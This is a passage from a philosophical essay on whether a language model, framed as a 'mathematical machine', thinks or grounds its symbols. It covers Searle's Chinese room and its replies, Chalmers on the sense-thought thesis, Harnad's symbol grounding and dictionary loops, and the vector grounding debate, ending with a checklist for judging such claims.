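2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. The rules refer only to the shapes of the characters.
3. He receives a third batch, with more rules, which tell him which characters to pass out of the room in response.
4. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he passes out answers, and the English rules the program.
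5. In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick, that his answers match those of a native speaker. He also answers questions in English, which he simply understands.

From outside, the Chinese answers are as good as the English ones. Inside, he understands the English stories completely and the Chinese ones not at all. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the argument to three lines, roughly these:

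1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

A language model differs from Schank's program because nobody wrote down its rules about restaurants. Searle claimed that such details don't matter, and the man in his room could run a language model too. The man would have a table of weights and instructions for multiplying and adding. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion of these operations for each token, so at one operation a second he would take more than 6,000 years to produce about a word. It is hard to be confident about whether this process would count as thinking.

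Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point with a thought experiment about a luminous room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Someone waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of electromagnetic waves, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to make visible light. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but thought that it used the wrong kind of computation. On their view the brain transforms vectors, which is also what a language model does. Searle had already considered machines that copy the brain. In his example, the man uses the rule book to decide which valves to open in water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But here he is relying on the feeling that plumbing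 can't understand, rather than on what he himself would know in the room.

### Whether the room as a whole understands

The systems reply, which Searle credits to Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese. The man is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters. Searle answers that the man could memorise the other parts and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which character means hamburger.

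This answer assumes that a man understands whatever any part of him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two good reasons to doubt that. Jack Copeland suggests that modules in the brain solve tensor equations so that people can catch cricket balls, though most people who catch them couldn't solve one on paper. David Cole notes that if someone outside asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is, or what he had for breakfast, the reply will come from the program and its database and won't give Searle's height or breakfast. The same room might answer in Korean as someone else, who denies knowing any Chinese. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than the man, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about what they understand.

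Searle complains that the systems reply "begs the question", because its defenders insist without argument that the system must understand. He adds that his stomach also takes things in, processes them and puts things out, and nobody credits it with understanding. Tim Crane accuses Searle of begging the question too, by simply denying the central thesis of AI. Both complaints are partly right. Cole's questions identify who would be doing the understanding if anyone were, but they don't establish that anyone is. The man's ignorance shows that a program need not give understanding to whoever carries it out. To conclude that nothing in the room understands, Searle must also assume that shuffling symbols can never amount to meaning, which his opponents deny. The thought experiment therefore leaves the question open, though anyone who thinks the mathematical machine understands its proofs now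 needs a reason beyond the proofs themselves.

### The robot reply

Searle attributes to Yale the reply that fits the machine in this case. Its defenders would put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that it could see, walk about, hammer nails and eat. They say this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have genuine understanding. The idea is attractive because people learn what a hamburger is by seeing, making and tasting hamburgers. It is also close to Harnad's proposal that symbols must be connected to perception and action.

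Searle responds that people who give this reply have conceded that understanding is more than symbol manipulation, because they add causal links to the world. He also argues that the links don't help, because the man can go inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors in the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before, although he has more symbols to handle and more rules to apply.

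This is fair as a description of the engineering. Chalmers (2023) observes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that language models and multimodal models both take in sequences of binary numbers, and that the processing may be much the same whether the numbers began as text or as an image. The man cannot tell from the camera's numbers that they came from a camera.

But Searle's second point, like his answer to the systems reply, depends on what the man knows, and it fails if the man is not the one who would do the understanding. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it saw, it might answer that it saw an old friend, while the man, if someone phoned him, would say that he saw four walls and some instruction books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines the robot smashing much of Tokyo while the man follows his rules, and nobody would convict him of it. Jerry Fodor argued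 that a man sitting in the robot's head may well be the wrong kind of causal link between its symbols and the world, but that this doesn't make every link wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right link was. Crane thinks that if the man acted among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant.

So the judge can consistently hold either of two positions. If the man's ignorance shows that the machine doesn't understand, adding the camera and the arm changes nothing. If it doesn't show that, the camera and the arm might matter, but then his ignorance was no reason to deny that the machine understood without them. Anyone who uses Searle's room to deny understanding to the machine without sensors, but grants it to the machine with sensors, needs a separate argument for the difference.

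### Whether thinking needs senses

One such argument is that a language model can't think because it has no senses, and genuine thought requires them. Chalmers rejects the second half of this, which he calls the sense-thought thesis: "Thinking requires having had the capacity to sense." His more exact version comes to this in symbols, where the box means "necessarily":

$$\Box\,\forall S\,\forall t\,\big[\text{Thinks}(S,t)\rightarrow \exists t'\le t:\ \text{CanSense}(S,t')\big]$$

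One thesis is that a being can think at a given time only if it could sense then or earlier. On this thesis, a person who has lost every sense can still think. The consequence for the mathematical machine is odd, because it found its proofs before its owners connected the cameras. If it had no senses until then, it cannot have been thinking when it found the proofs, though it may think from that day on.

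The thesis covers all possible thinkers, so many philosophers who thought that people need senses to think would have rejected it. Aristotle and Aquinas held that human thought depends on the senses, but they allowed that God and the angels think without them. Chalmers defines sensing as broadly as he can because he wants to refute even a weak version of the thesis. He counts something as sensing if it involves input from outside, sensory experience, or picture-like representation. Bodily senses count, and introspection does not. Under this definition, receiving typed text counts as sensing, so the thesis does not rule out thought in a machine that reads its problems from a prompt. Anyone who wants to use the thesis against such a machine has to define sensing more narrowly.

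Chalmers's counterexample is a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and lacks even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna came close with his floating man, whom God creates fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna says this man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man has senses that he isn't using. Helen Keller doesn't qualify either, because she had touch, smell and taste, and a human born with no senses at all would probably never develop thought. Chalmers therefore uses a possible AI system with no inputs or outputs, which for simplicity thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The usual proof multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds one, and the result must have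 a prime factor that isn't on the list. This reasoning doesn't seem to require senses or a body.

The argument then runs:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. What is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless something defeats the inference.
3. Nothing does.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

The third step needs the most defence. In 1700 someone could have conceived of water without hydrogen, but chemists later discovered that hydrogen is part of what water is. Thinking might likewise have a hidden essence that involves sensing. The AI system would then only be "schminking", doing something that resembles thinking but isn't. Chalmers doubts that the word "thinking" works this way, since Martians could think very differently from humans. He adds that schminking would be nearly as good as thinking. His main answer is that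 nobody has found a plausible essence of this sort, and he goes through the candidates.

Strong concept empiricism is the view that sensory experience or representation is part of every concept. If true, it would defeat the argument, but the evidence supports it only for some concepts, plausibly including red but not two. Research on how people represent abstract matters such as mathematics suggests that they use representations not tied to any particular sense. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading concept empiricist, accepts that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

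Strong externalism is the view that all thought depends partly on relations to the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam gave good reasons to believe this about thoughts about water, since people on a planet where a different liquid filled the lakes would mean that liquid by "water". Tyler Burge extended the point to any concept that a person borrows from a community of speakers, including the concept of two. But a being that had not borrowed its concept of two from anyone could still think that two plus two is four, and neither argument applies to that thought.

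On the strong embodied view, all thinking involves the body, and on a strong enactive view, all thinking involves bodily action. Chalmers again finds good evidence that such claims hold for some thinking, but poor evidence that they hold for all of it. Arithmetic, for example, may require mental action, such as carrying out a step, without requiring bodily action. He reaches the same conclusion about the extended mind, the idea that notebooks and other tools can be part of a mind. He and Andy Clark proposed that idea by comparing thinking that uses tools with thinking inside the head, so they assumed that some thinking happens inside the head.

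Chalmers calls these arguments "far from conclusive", and someone may yet find the hidden essence. They are still persuasive for arithmetic, because his opponents have to show that every possible thought needs the senses, and their evidence covers only certain human thoughts. He is more cautious about the rest of mathematics, since geometry may involve spatial thinking. This matters because several of this year's results, including those on the unit distance and Kakeya conjectures, are about points and needles in space.

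### What a pure thinker could think

A pure thinker could have concepts of number, logic, itself, thinking and cause. With these it could think "I think, therefore I am", or that something other than itself causes its thoughts. It could also consider a scientific hypothesis in outline, such as that certain quantities obey a certain law, without knowing which quantities they are. Chalmers calls such a being largely a structuralist thinker, since it can grasp how things relate but not what they are like.

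A pure thinker could not fully possess the concepts of red, loud or painful. It would be like Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows all the science of colour but has lived her whole life in a black and white room. It could not fully grasp walking or dancing, or know how to ride a bicycle. Because it has perceived nothing, it also could not point something out as "that". Chalmers thinks it could have the mathematician's concept of space but perhaps not the one that comes from seeing and moving. The mathematician's concept may be all that the Kakeya conjecture requires.

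The mathematical machine is better off than this even before it gets cameras, because it reads and writes. Chalmers calls a pure thinker with language a pure thinker/talker. It could come to think about Barack Obama himself by reading sentences about him, as people do who know him only from newspapers. It would still have only a partial concept of red. Cameras might complete that concept if they gave the machine sensory experience, but nobody knows whether they would. Experiments on added vision bear more on its performance than on its experience. Chalmers leans tentatively towards the view that a model is already doing something like sensing if it handles an image well when the image is spelled out as text.

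None of this answers Searle, because Chalmers explicitly sets aside general arguments against AI, such as the Chinese room. Refuting the sense-thought thesis removes only one objection to machine thought. Searle and Chalmers disagree about almost everything here, but neither thinks a machine needs cameras to think.

### Embodied and enactive objections

Enactive philosophers would resist the idea of a pure thinker because they hold that an organism's bodily action is part of what perception and cognition are. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) re-examined a similar thought experiment, in which a vat keeps a brain alive and conscious outside any body. They argued that a vat that could do this would have to do so much of a body's work that it would be a substitute body, and the brain would therefore be an embodied agent.

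This is a good warning against relying on what one can easily imagine, as the first step of the conceivability argument does. Chalmers also imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, but no conscious being could be a pure thinker if all consciousness needed a living body and a living body always sensed its own condition. Thompson and Cosmelli were writing about the biological requirements of consciousness, however, and a machine with no brain may not share them. Chalmers also notes that a pure thinker would still be possible if a being with no conscious experience could think.

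Other enactive work concerns language models directly. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". In their view, it performs tasks that are structured around a purpose but has no purposes of its own, and it lacks both a sensorimotor and a biological body. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) adds that people don't make sense of things together with a chatbot as they do with each other. Because the model lacks true linguistic agency, the human has to do more to keep the conversation meaningful. These claims concern agency and shared conversation, so both could be true of a system that correctly judges that there are infinitely many primes. Adding a robot arm would only partly answer the objection about the body, because the system would still lack a biological one.

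Alva Noë goes further. In a passage quoted in Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, he writes that any intelligence around pencils or calculators belongs to their users and inventors, and that the same is true of digital technology. This fits a calculator well but the Riemann proof badly, because the user hasn't mastered large parts of it and the people who built Claude didn't know how to prove the hypothesis. Perhaps the proof took no intelligence to find, but Noë would need to argue for that separately.

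Lifeboat Foundation's *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* separates the question of whether computers can be intelligent from the scientific question of how humans and other animals are intelligent. The evidence for embodiment is mostly about the second question. It gives good reason to expect that a machine without a body thinks differently from a person, if it thinks at all, but much less reason to conclude that it doesn't think.

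### The verdicts, and how people switch between them

The table applies each criterion to the machine, assuming it is a language model running on an ordinary computer. The sense-thought thesis, which has its own row, is only a necessary condition for thinking, so satisfying it doesn't show that anything thinks.

| Criterion | Text only | With cameras, microphones and an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in conversation | Thinks if it passes for a person on any subject; proofs alone don't count | Same verdict, because the interrogator sees only typed text |
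| Causal powers | Doesn't think, if all it does is run a program | Same verdict, because it still only runs a program |
| Functional organisation | Depends on its inner workings, which the proofs don't reveal | May improve, because some functionalists require states that perception causes and that guide action |
| Prediction by attributed beliefs | Thinks to some degree, if "it wants a bound on this term" predicts its next step | Probably thinks to a greater degree, because there is more behaviour to predict |
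| Sense-thought thesis | Can't think, unless text counts as sensing | May think from now on, but wasn't thinking when it found the proofs |

The cameras can change the verdict in the last three rows but not in the first two. Judgement goes wrong when someone switches rows after seeing the result. Suppose a sceptic says the machine doesn't think because it has never sensed anything. Its owners then connect the cameras, and it describes a cup and picks it up. The sceptic now says that thought needs a living body. That may be true, but then the lack of senses was never the sceptic's real reason, and the cameras were never a test. An enthusiast might make the same mistake in reverse. He promises that the machine will prove itself by passing for a person in conversation, and when it fails, he says that only its inner organisation ever mattered.

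Defenders of what Searle called the many mansions reply said that if thought requires special causal powers, engineers will one day build machines that have them, and that will be artificial intelligence too. His only objection was that they had replaced a precise claim about programs with the claim that AI is whatever produces cognition, which nothing could refute. But Searle also changed his own claim. In 1980 he argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and by 2010 he was saying that he had shown it isn't enough for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this.

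The switch is easy to miss when one word covers both criteria. *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023) separates behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding. Chalmers thought that the models of the time might do the first but not the second. If two people agree on both points but still argue over whether the machine "really" understands, they may disagree only about what the word means.

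People are sometimes right to change a criterion. Searle rejected a theory of belief because it implied that thermostats have beliefs. This was a sensible test, since nearly everyone is surer about thermostats than about theories of belief. But nobody can test a criterion on the mathematical machine, because whether that machine thinks is the question in dispute. The judge should therefore settle on a criterion using people, animals and thermostats. Before anyone plugs in the camera, the judge should write down the criterion and the result that would count against the machine. A functionalist, for instance, could agree in advance to rule against the machine if altering its internal representation of a lemma did not affect the steps that are supposed to depend on that lemma.

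## Whether a system's symbols mean anything to it

If someone alters a machine's internal representation of a lemma and the machine's later steps change to match, the representation evidently affects the proof. This leaves open what the representation is about, and whether it is about anything apart from the way people read it. The same questions arise for a pocket calculator. The "7" inside it has a precise effect on what the calculator does next, yet most people would say that the "7" stands for a number only because somebody reads the display.

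### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad explains the problem with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up the word for "zebra" and finds the characters for "striped" and "horse". She looks up "horse", finds more characters, and looks those up too. The dictionary has a limited number of words and defines each one with others, so every search eventually leads back to a word she has already looked up, and she never learns what any of them means.

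If she already speaks another language, the task is very hard but not hopeless. Codebreakers have done something similar using their own language, their experience of the world and word frequencies. If she has to learn Chinese as her first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible, and that a computer with only symbols is in the same position. He adds in a footnote that more text would not help, even all of Chinese literature and every Chinese computer program.

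Engineers have since tried roughly this with language models, which now write fluent Chinese. That doesn't refute him, because he was asking what the symbols mean to the system. He says in another footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols do everything people want from a machine, people have no reason to demand more of them. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but on his account a machine could be superhuman at mathematics even if its symbols meant nothing to it.

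Harnad treated Searle's Chinese room as another example of the same problem, but he thought the right kind of system could solve it by grounding its symbols.

### From "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra"

Harnad's solution starts with perception. The system keeps a copy of the shape a horse casts on the eye, and Harnad calls this copy an iconic representation. The system can lay one icon over another to tell whether two horses look alike and how much they differ, without knowing what a horse is. But it can't identify horses from icons alone, because the shapes of horses blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys.

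To identify horses, the system needs a detector for features that horses share but the animals it might confuse with them lack. Harnad calls the detector's output a categorical representation. Evolution may have built in a few detectors, but the system has to learn most of them. He suggests that a neural network could learn them by taking in many icons, receiving feedback about their names, and adjusting its weights until it named them correctly. "Horse" is then the name for whatever sets off one detector, and "stripes" the name for whatever sets off another.

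Even at this stage "horse" has no meaning, according to Harnad, because it is only a label that the system produces when a horse appears. What is missing is the ability to combine names into statements, such as:

$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse}\ \&\ \text{stripes}$$

The system can recognise the first zebra it meets by using the two detectors it already has, so "zebra" inherits its grounding from the words in its definition. Harnad thought that definitions could supply the rest of a language in the same way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

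Under this scheme, connecting a camera to the machine would give it only images. Harnad says that an icon doesn't mean the thing it depicts, just as the image in a camera doesn't. The machine would also have to learn detectors and tie them to the words it already uses. Harnad's test is whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He admits that even passing this test would not guarantee subjective meaning.

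The scheme also has trouble explaining mistakes. Harnad takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people first apply the word "gold" to shiny yellow metal and later discover that some of it is fool's gold. Harnad thinks "gold" was the right word all along for what they were trying to pick out. That seems correct, but their original detector responded to both substances, so the detector alone can't explain why it was a mistake to call fool's gold "gold".

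### The smallest set of words to ground

Because definitions can pass grounding on, a system needs direct grounding for only some of its words. A toy dictionary shows how to find them:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | a horse with stripes |
| rider | one who rides a horse |
| horse | an animal one can ride |
| animal | a horse, or anything like it |
| ride | to be on an animal |
| stripe | a line on something |
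| line | a stripe, or anything like it |

Leave out the small grammatical words, and draw an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define:

```
animal → horse → animal
animal → ride → horse
stripe → line → stripe
horse, ride → rider
horse, stripe → zebra
```

No definition uses "rider" or "zebra", so a learner can leave them until the end. The other five words lie on loops. She can learn a word from its definition only if she already knows every word in the definition, so she cannot learn any word in a loop this way until she has learned one of the loop's words in some other way. The loop between "animal" and "horse" shares no word with the loop between "stripe" and "line", so she must learn at least two words in some other way.

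Two words are enough if she chooses well. If she can recognise horses and stripes, she can learn "animal" from "horse", "ride" from "animal" and "line" from "stripe", and then "rider" and "zebra". She could also start with "animal" instead of "horse", "line" instead of "stripe", or both, so this dictionary has four smallest sets of starting words. "Ride" could not replace "horse", because she would still need "animal" to learn "horse" and "horse" to learn "animal".

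A set of directly grounded words is sufficient if deleting those words from the graph leaves no loops. Mathematicians call the smallest such set a minimum feedback vertex set.

Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues applied this method to full-size dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016). They repeatedly removed words that defined no others, as with "rider" and "zebra" above, until they reached a kernel of about 10% of the dictionary. The smallest grounding sets contained about 1% of the dictionary's words, and each dictionary had a huge number of these sets. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog post responding to research on language models, Harnad puts the size of such a set at around 1,000 words. He says that people don't all need the same set and probably ground more than the minimum.

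This result assumes that a definition is good enough to convey a meaning, but "a horse with stripes" also fits a horse that someone has painted. Harnad answers that definitions can be approximate without harm, and that the problem with a dictionary is that its definitions are circular. If he is right, a system needs surprisingly little direct grounding, but it does need some. By his account, a language model trained only on text has none, regardless of how much text it was trained on.

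### How much help a designer may give

In Harnad's scheme, a trainer has to tell the network which icons are horses. The trainer already knows what "horse" means, so perhaps the meaning comes from the trainer and the system never acquires it for itself.

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi turned this worry into a standard for judging proposed solutions. Their "zero semantical commitment condition" forbids designers to build meanings into the system and anyone else to supply them from outside. The system may use its own abilities to compute and perceive, but it has to produce the meanings itself. They examined eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them violated the condition.

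Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, claimed success three years later in *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* (2008). His evidence was a series of language games in which artificial agents, some of them robots with cameras, began with no words for colours. In a typical round, two agents look at the same few colour samples. The speaker chooses one and finds a category that separates it from the others, or makes one if it has none. It then says its word for that category, or invents one. The hearer guesses which sample the speaker meant, and the speaker shows whether the guess was right. Both agents strengthen the link between the word and the category they used if the guess was right, and weaken it or learn a new link if it was wrong. Over many rounds, the population settles on a shared set of colour words, and the agents' categories become more alike.

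Nobody gave these agents a dictionary or told them which colours to distinguish, so this is an advance on having a trainer supply the names. Someone who accepts Taddeo and Floridi's condition can still object that the designers supplied a lot, since they chose the game, made success in it the agents' goal, and programmed the agents to treat pointing as a way of picking something out.

This objection may set too strict a condition. A child would probably fail it too, since parents teach children the names of things and evolution has given them eyes tuned to certain differences. A standard that excludes children can't be a standard for whether symbols mean anything. Steels's experiments are also limited because naming a colour is a very small part of using a language. By Harnad's test, a colour name on its own is still only a label, because the agent can't yet combine it with other words to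 state anything.

### The vector grounding problem

A language model plainly breaks Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because its training text comes from people whose words already mean something. Two philosophers, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models nevertheless have states that are about the world. They ask Harnad's question about vectors instead of symbols, and begin by separating five relations that researchers have all called grounding:

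| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs in the world |
| Sensorimotor | the system's own images of dogs, or movements towards them |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what another speaker means by "dog" in a conversation |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This objection applies even to Harnad's solution. If a system ties "dog" to its stored image of a dog, one can still ask what makes the image about dogs. Harnad would answer that a causal connection runs from the animal through the eye to the image. But then the causal connection is what makes the image about dogs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no reason why it has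 to run through the system's own senses.

Their account of referential grounding comes from philosophers' theories of how brain states represent things. It has two conditions, which the peer-reviewed version of 2026 keeps:

1. The state carries information about something in the world because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information, which gives it the function of doing so.

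The system must also use the information, so smoke that nobody notices represents nothing. The second condition allows for error. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured animals whose cells detected them. When an optical illusion activates these cells where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene. This also resolves the fool's gold problem, because a detector's target depends on which responses helped to keep it in use, not on everything it responds to.

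They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people write about a world that affects them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts still refer to it because they learned about it from other people. A language model is connected to uranium in the same way, through what people have written.

To show how a model could meet the second condition, they look at the training that follows basic text prediction. Suppose people compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, and training then makes such answers more likely. A model asked for the capital of Australia might tend to say Sydney, because Sydney appears in so much text, but the raters prefer Canberra. Internal states that help produce "Canberra" persist through the training because they carry correct information about Australia. If the model later says "Sydney",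 it fails by a standard that depends on the facts about Australia, not on which word was statistically likely to come next.

They also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. The same few facts can appear in a very large number of sentences, so a model may predict the sentences more efficiently by tracking the facts than by memorising each sentence. Their best example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and came to represent the state of the board. They expect this to happen mostly in areas with strict rules, and mathematics is an obvious candidate.

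On this account, two identical models could differ in what their symbols mean because they have different histories. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights exactly match those of a trained model by chance. It would print the same proofs as the trained model, but at first its states would not represent anything, because nothing had selected them. A little further training could begin to change that. This implies that no test of what a machine can do, and no inspection of its current workings, could settle whether its symbols mean something, which many readers will find hard to accept.

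Jumbly Grindrod objects to the argument about accuracy, finding it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should give a model meaning when its abilities come mostly from the earlier stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate matters, since simple animals have meaningful states and an impressive machine might have none. This is a good reply, and it also means the mathematical machine's skill isn't evidence that its symbols are grounded.

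A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so training may select for states that track the raters' beliefs rather than the facts. This hardly matters where those beliefs are reliable, but it could on difficult questions. In mathematics, engineers can avoid the problem by training a model against a proof checker, which rejects an invalid step even if people find it convincing.

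In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary for the Brains Blog, Wojciech Kryszak raised another objection. A heating system's controller also has internal states that people tuned to guide successful behaviour, and it is hard to see how these differ from a language model's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents temperature in a very modest way, since they say explicitly that having states with content doesn't require a mind or understanding. But their conclusion is then more limited than it first sounds, because their theory may show that a model's state is about uranium without showing that uranium means anything to the model in the sense most people care about.

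### Whether borrowed grounding counts

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reject the claim that a model's connection to the world is its own. They argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. The two sides agree on much of how the connection arises, including that it runs through human writers, but disagree about whether such a connection is enough to ground the model's symbols.

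Floridi and colleagues describe two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults written material and interprets it. On the machine route, the person types a prompt, a trained model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. In their account, people also have a direct link to the world through experience. The machine route has no such link, and only the human reader's interpretation connects its tokens to meanings.

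They compare this with the difference between mentioning a sentence and using it. Someone who says that "Snow is white" has three words is mentioning the sentence, while someone who uses it makes a claim about snow. In their view, a language model can only mention sentences. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", but it has no access to Paris to check the claim. They accept that a model's internal states might track features of the world, but call this tracking parasitic on what people have already done.

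The example of uranium seems to count against them, since people also rely on testimony for most of what they know. They could answer using Harnad's dictionary. Someone who has never seen uranium can learn that it is a heavy metal, and she has lifted heavy things and handled metal, so her word is indirectly grounded in her own experience. Harnad says the same of blind people who learn about colours from the sighted, because they understand the descriptions through words they have grounded themselves. A language model's words trace back only to other people's experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this total dependence makes models substantially different from living things, but they don't think it prevents reference.

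The two sides seem to be partly answering different questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a state is about uranium independently of anyone's interpretation, while Harnad asks whether the system could recognise and handle the things its words stand for. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad complains that they are talking about something other than what he meant, and says he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" is. He thinks a language model inside an independent robot "would have a shot at it", provided the robot could do more or less everything a person can.

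Floridi and colleagues are more doubtful about robots. They argue that a camera only provides another human-made representation, and that a robot processes sensor data without the experience that grounds human concepts. The first argument would also count against human vision, because an eye turns light into signals too, and the brain has only those signals to work with. Their case must therefore rest on the robot's lack of experience, which is a claim about consciousness and needs its own defence. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether a sufficiently rich connection between sensing and acting could one day be enough for grounding.

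Their framework also fits new mathematics poorly. They count an answer as sound if everything it asserts is among the things an ideally placed person could have got from reliable written material:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Here *h* is the situation of the person asking, and the two sets contain the claims reached by the machine route and the human route. Anything in the first set but not the second is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a customer-support chatbot, run by the payments company Klarna, that correctly answers a question about computer programming. This counts as a failure because the company's own material doesn't cover programming. Under this definition, either an ideal reader could already have derived the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the published literature, which would make that reader a better mathematician than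 anyone alive, or the proof is a hallucination even though several independent programs have accepted it. Floridi and colleagues do allow that a hallucination can be true. Still, "borrowed patterns" seems a poor explanation of how a machine found a proof that nobody had written. Their point about the missing arrow still holds, because finding a new proof doesn't give the machine any experience of the world.

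The dispute continued in 2026. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector version of the grounding problem remains unsolved. Rhee takes a middle position, arguing that if a model's states can refer at all, it is only because people have used words to refer to things, leaving patterns in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations.

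### What "7" refers to

The examples in this debate are things like horses, uranium and Paris, which can affect other things. The number 7 can't, so no causal chain leads from it to a brain or a computer. Smoke carries information about fire because sometimes there is no fire. Nothing can carry information about 7 in this way, because facts about 7, such as its being prime, never change. Read strictly, Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition would rule out grounded thoughts about 7 for people as well as machines. Mathematicians do mean something by "7", so numbers probably need a different account.

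Philosophers disagree about what that account is. Platonists think that 7 is an object outside space and time, and formalists think that "7" is a piece in a game of symbols and refers to nothing. Structuralists think that 7 is a position in a pattern, the one reached by taking seven steps from zero. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf gave a good reason to take positions seriously in *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965). Mathematicians can build the numbers out of sets in more than one way. Both of these work if 0 is the empty set:

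$$7=\{0,1,2,3,4,5,6\}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 7=\{6\}$$

The number 3 is a member of 7 on the left but not on the right, yet every sum and every fact about primes is the same in both. Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one set over the other, which suggests that it depends only on where 7 comes in the sequence.

Lean defines the natural numbers in just this way:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
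  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

This definition states that zero is a number and that every number has a successor, and 7 is `succ` applied to zero seven times. A formal library is therefore like Harnad's dictionary, except that its definitions don't go in circles. Each one relies on earlier ones, back to basic rules like these. The chain never reaches anything that someone could see or touch, so the remaining question is whether rules can give a symbol its meaning.

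Logical words can plausibly get their meaning from rules of inference alone. From "A and B" one may infer A and also B, and from A together with B one may infer "A and B". It is hard to think of anything else someone would need to learn about what "and" means in logic. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this exception to their argument about referential grounding. They say that if a language model has learned the right pattern of inferences, its "and" may be as meaningful as it can be.

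Rules can give a word its meaning only if they don't make the rest of the language useless. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with rules that let one infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Together these rules allow anyone to prove any statement from any other, so nobody could use "tonk" to say anything in particular.

In pure arithmetic, "7" seems much closer to "and" than to "horse", because its place in the sequence determines every arithmetical fact about it. However, the usual rules of arithmetic, if stated in the simplest kind of logic, also fit strange number systems that contain extra numbers after all the ordinary ones. The position of 7 is the same in all of these systems, but the rules don't fully determine what "every natural number" covers. Harnad makes a similar but more general point, that manipulating symbols cannot capture their intended interpretation.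 He suggests that mathematicians' intuitions about what their symbols mean might ultimately rest on perception. Perception can't be the whole answer, though, since nobody has seen all the natural numbers.

If the inferential role of "7" in a proof is enough to give it meaning for people, it is probably enough for a machine too. A machine that had mastered the inferences would then not need a camera to mean by "7" what a number theorist means. Harnad would disagree about the machine, because he regards mathematics as a purely syntactic part of language that a system can carry out without understanding it.

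Applied mathematics is different because a system cannot know from arithmetic alone that there are seven apples on a table. It must also be able to recognise apples and tell one from another. Similarly, in the proof of the Navier–Stokes result, "velocity" and "pressure" name functions that satisfy certain equations, and a machine could prove the result without having any state that is about water. The machine could learn something about water from the theorem only if its word "pressure" had the kind of grounding that "horse" needs.

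### A checklist for the judge

A judge can put these questions to any claim that a machine's symbols do or don't mean something to it:

1. Which word is the claim about? "7", "pressure" and "horse" can get different verdicts in the same machine.
2. Which of the five kinds of grounding is the evidence about, and is the conclusion about the same kind?
3. If one follows the word's definition back as far as it goes, does the trail end in rules of inference, in the system's own ability to recognise something, or in other people's text?
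4. Could the system misuse the word by a standard that comes from the thing itself? If so, what in its training or history set that standard?
5. How much did people supply, and would a child pass if the judge held her to the same rule?
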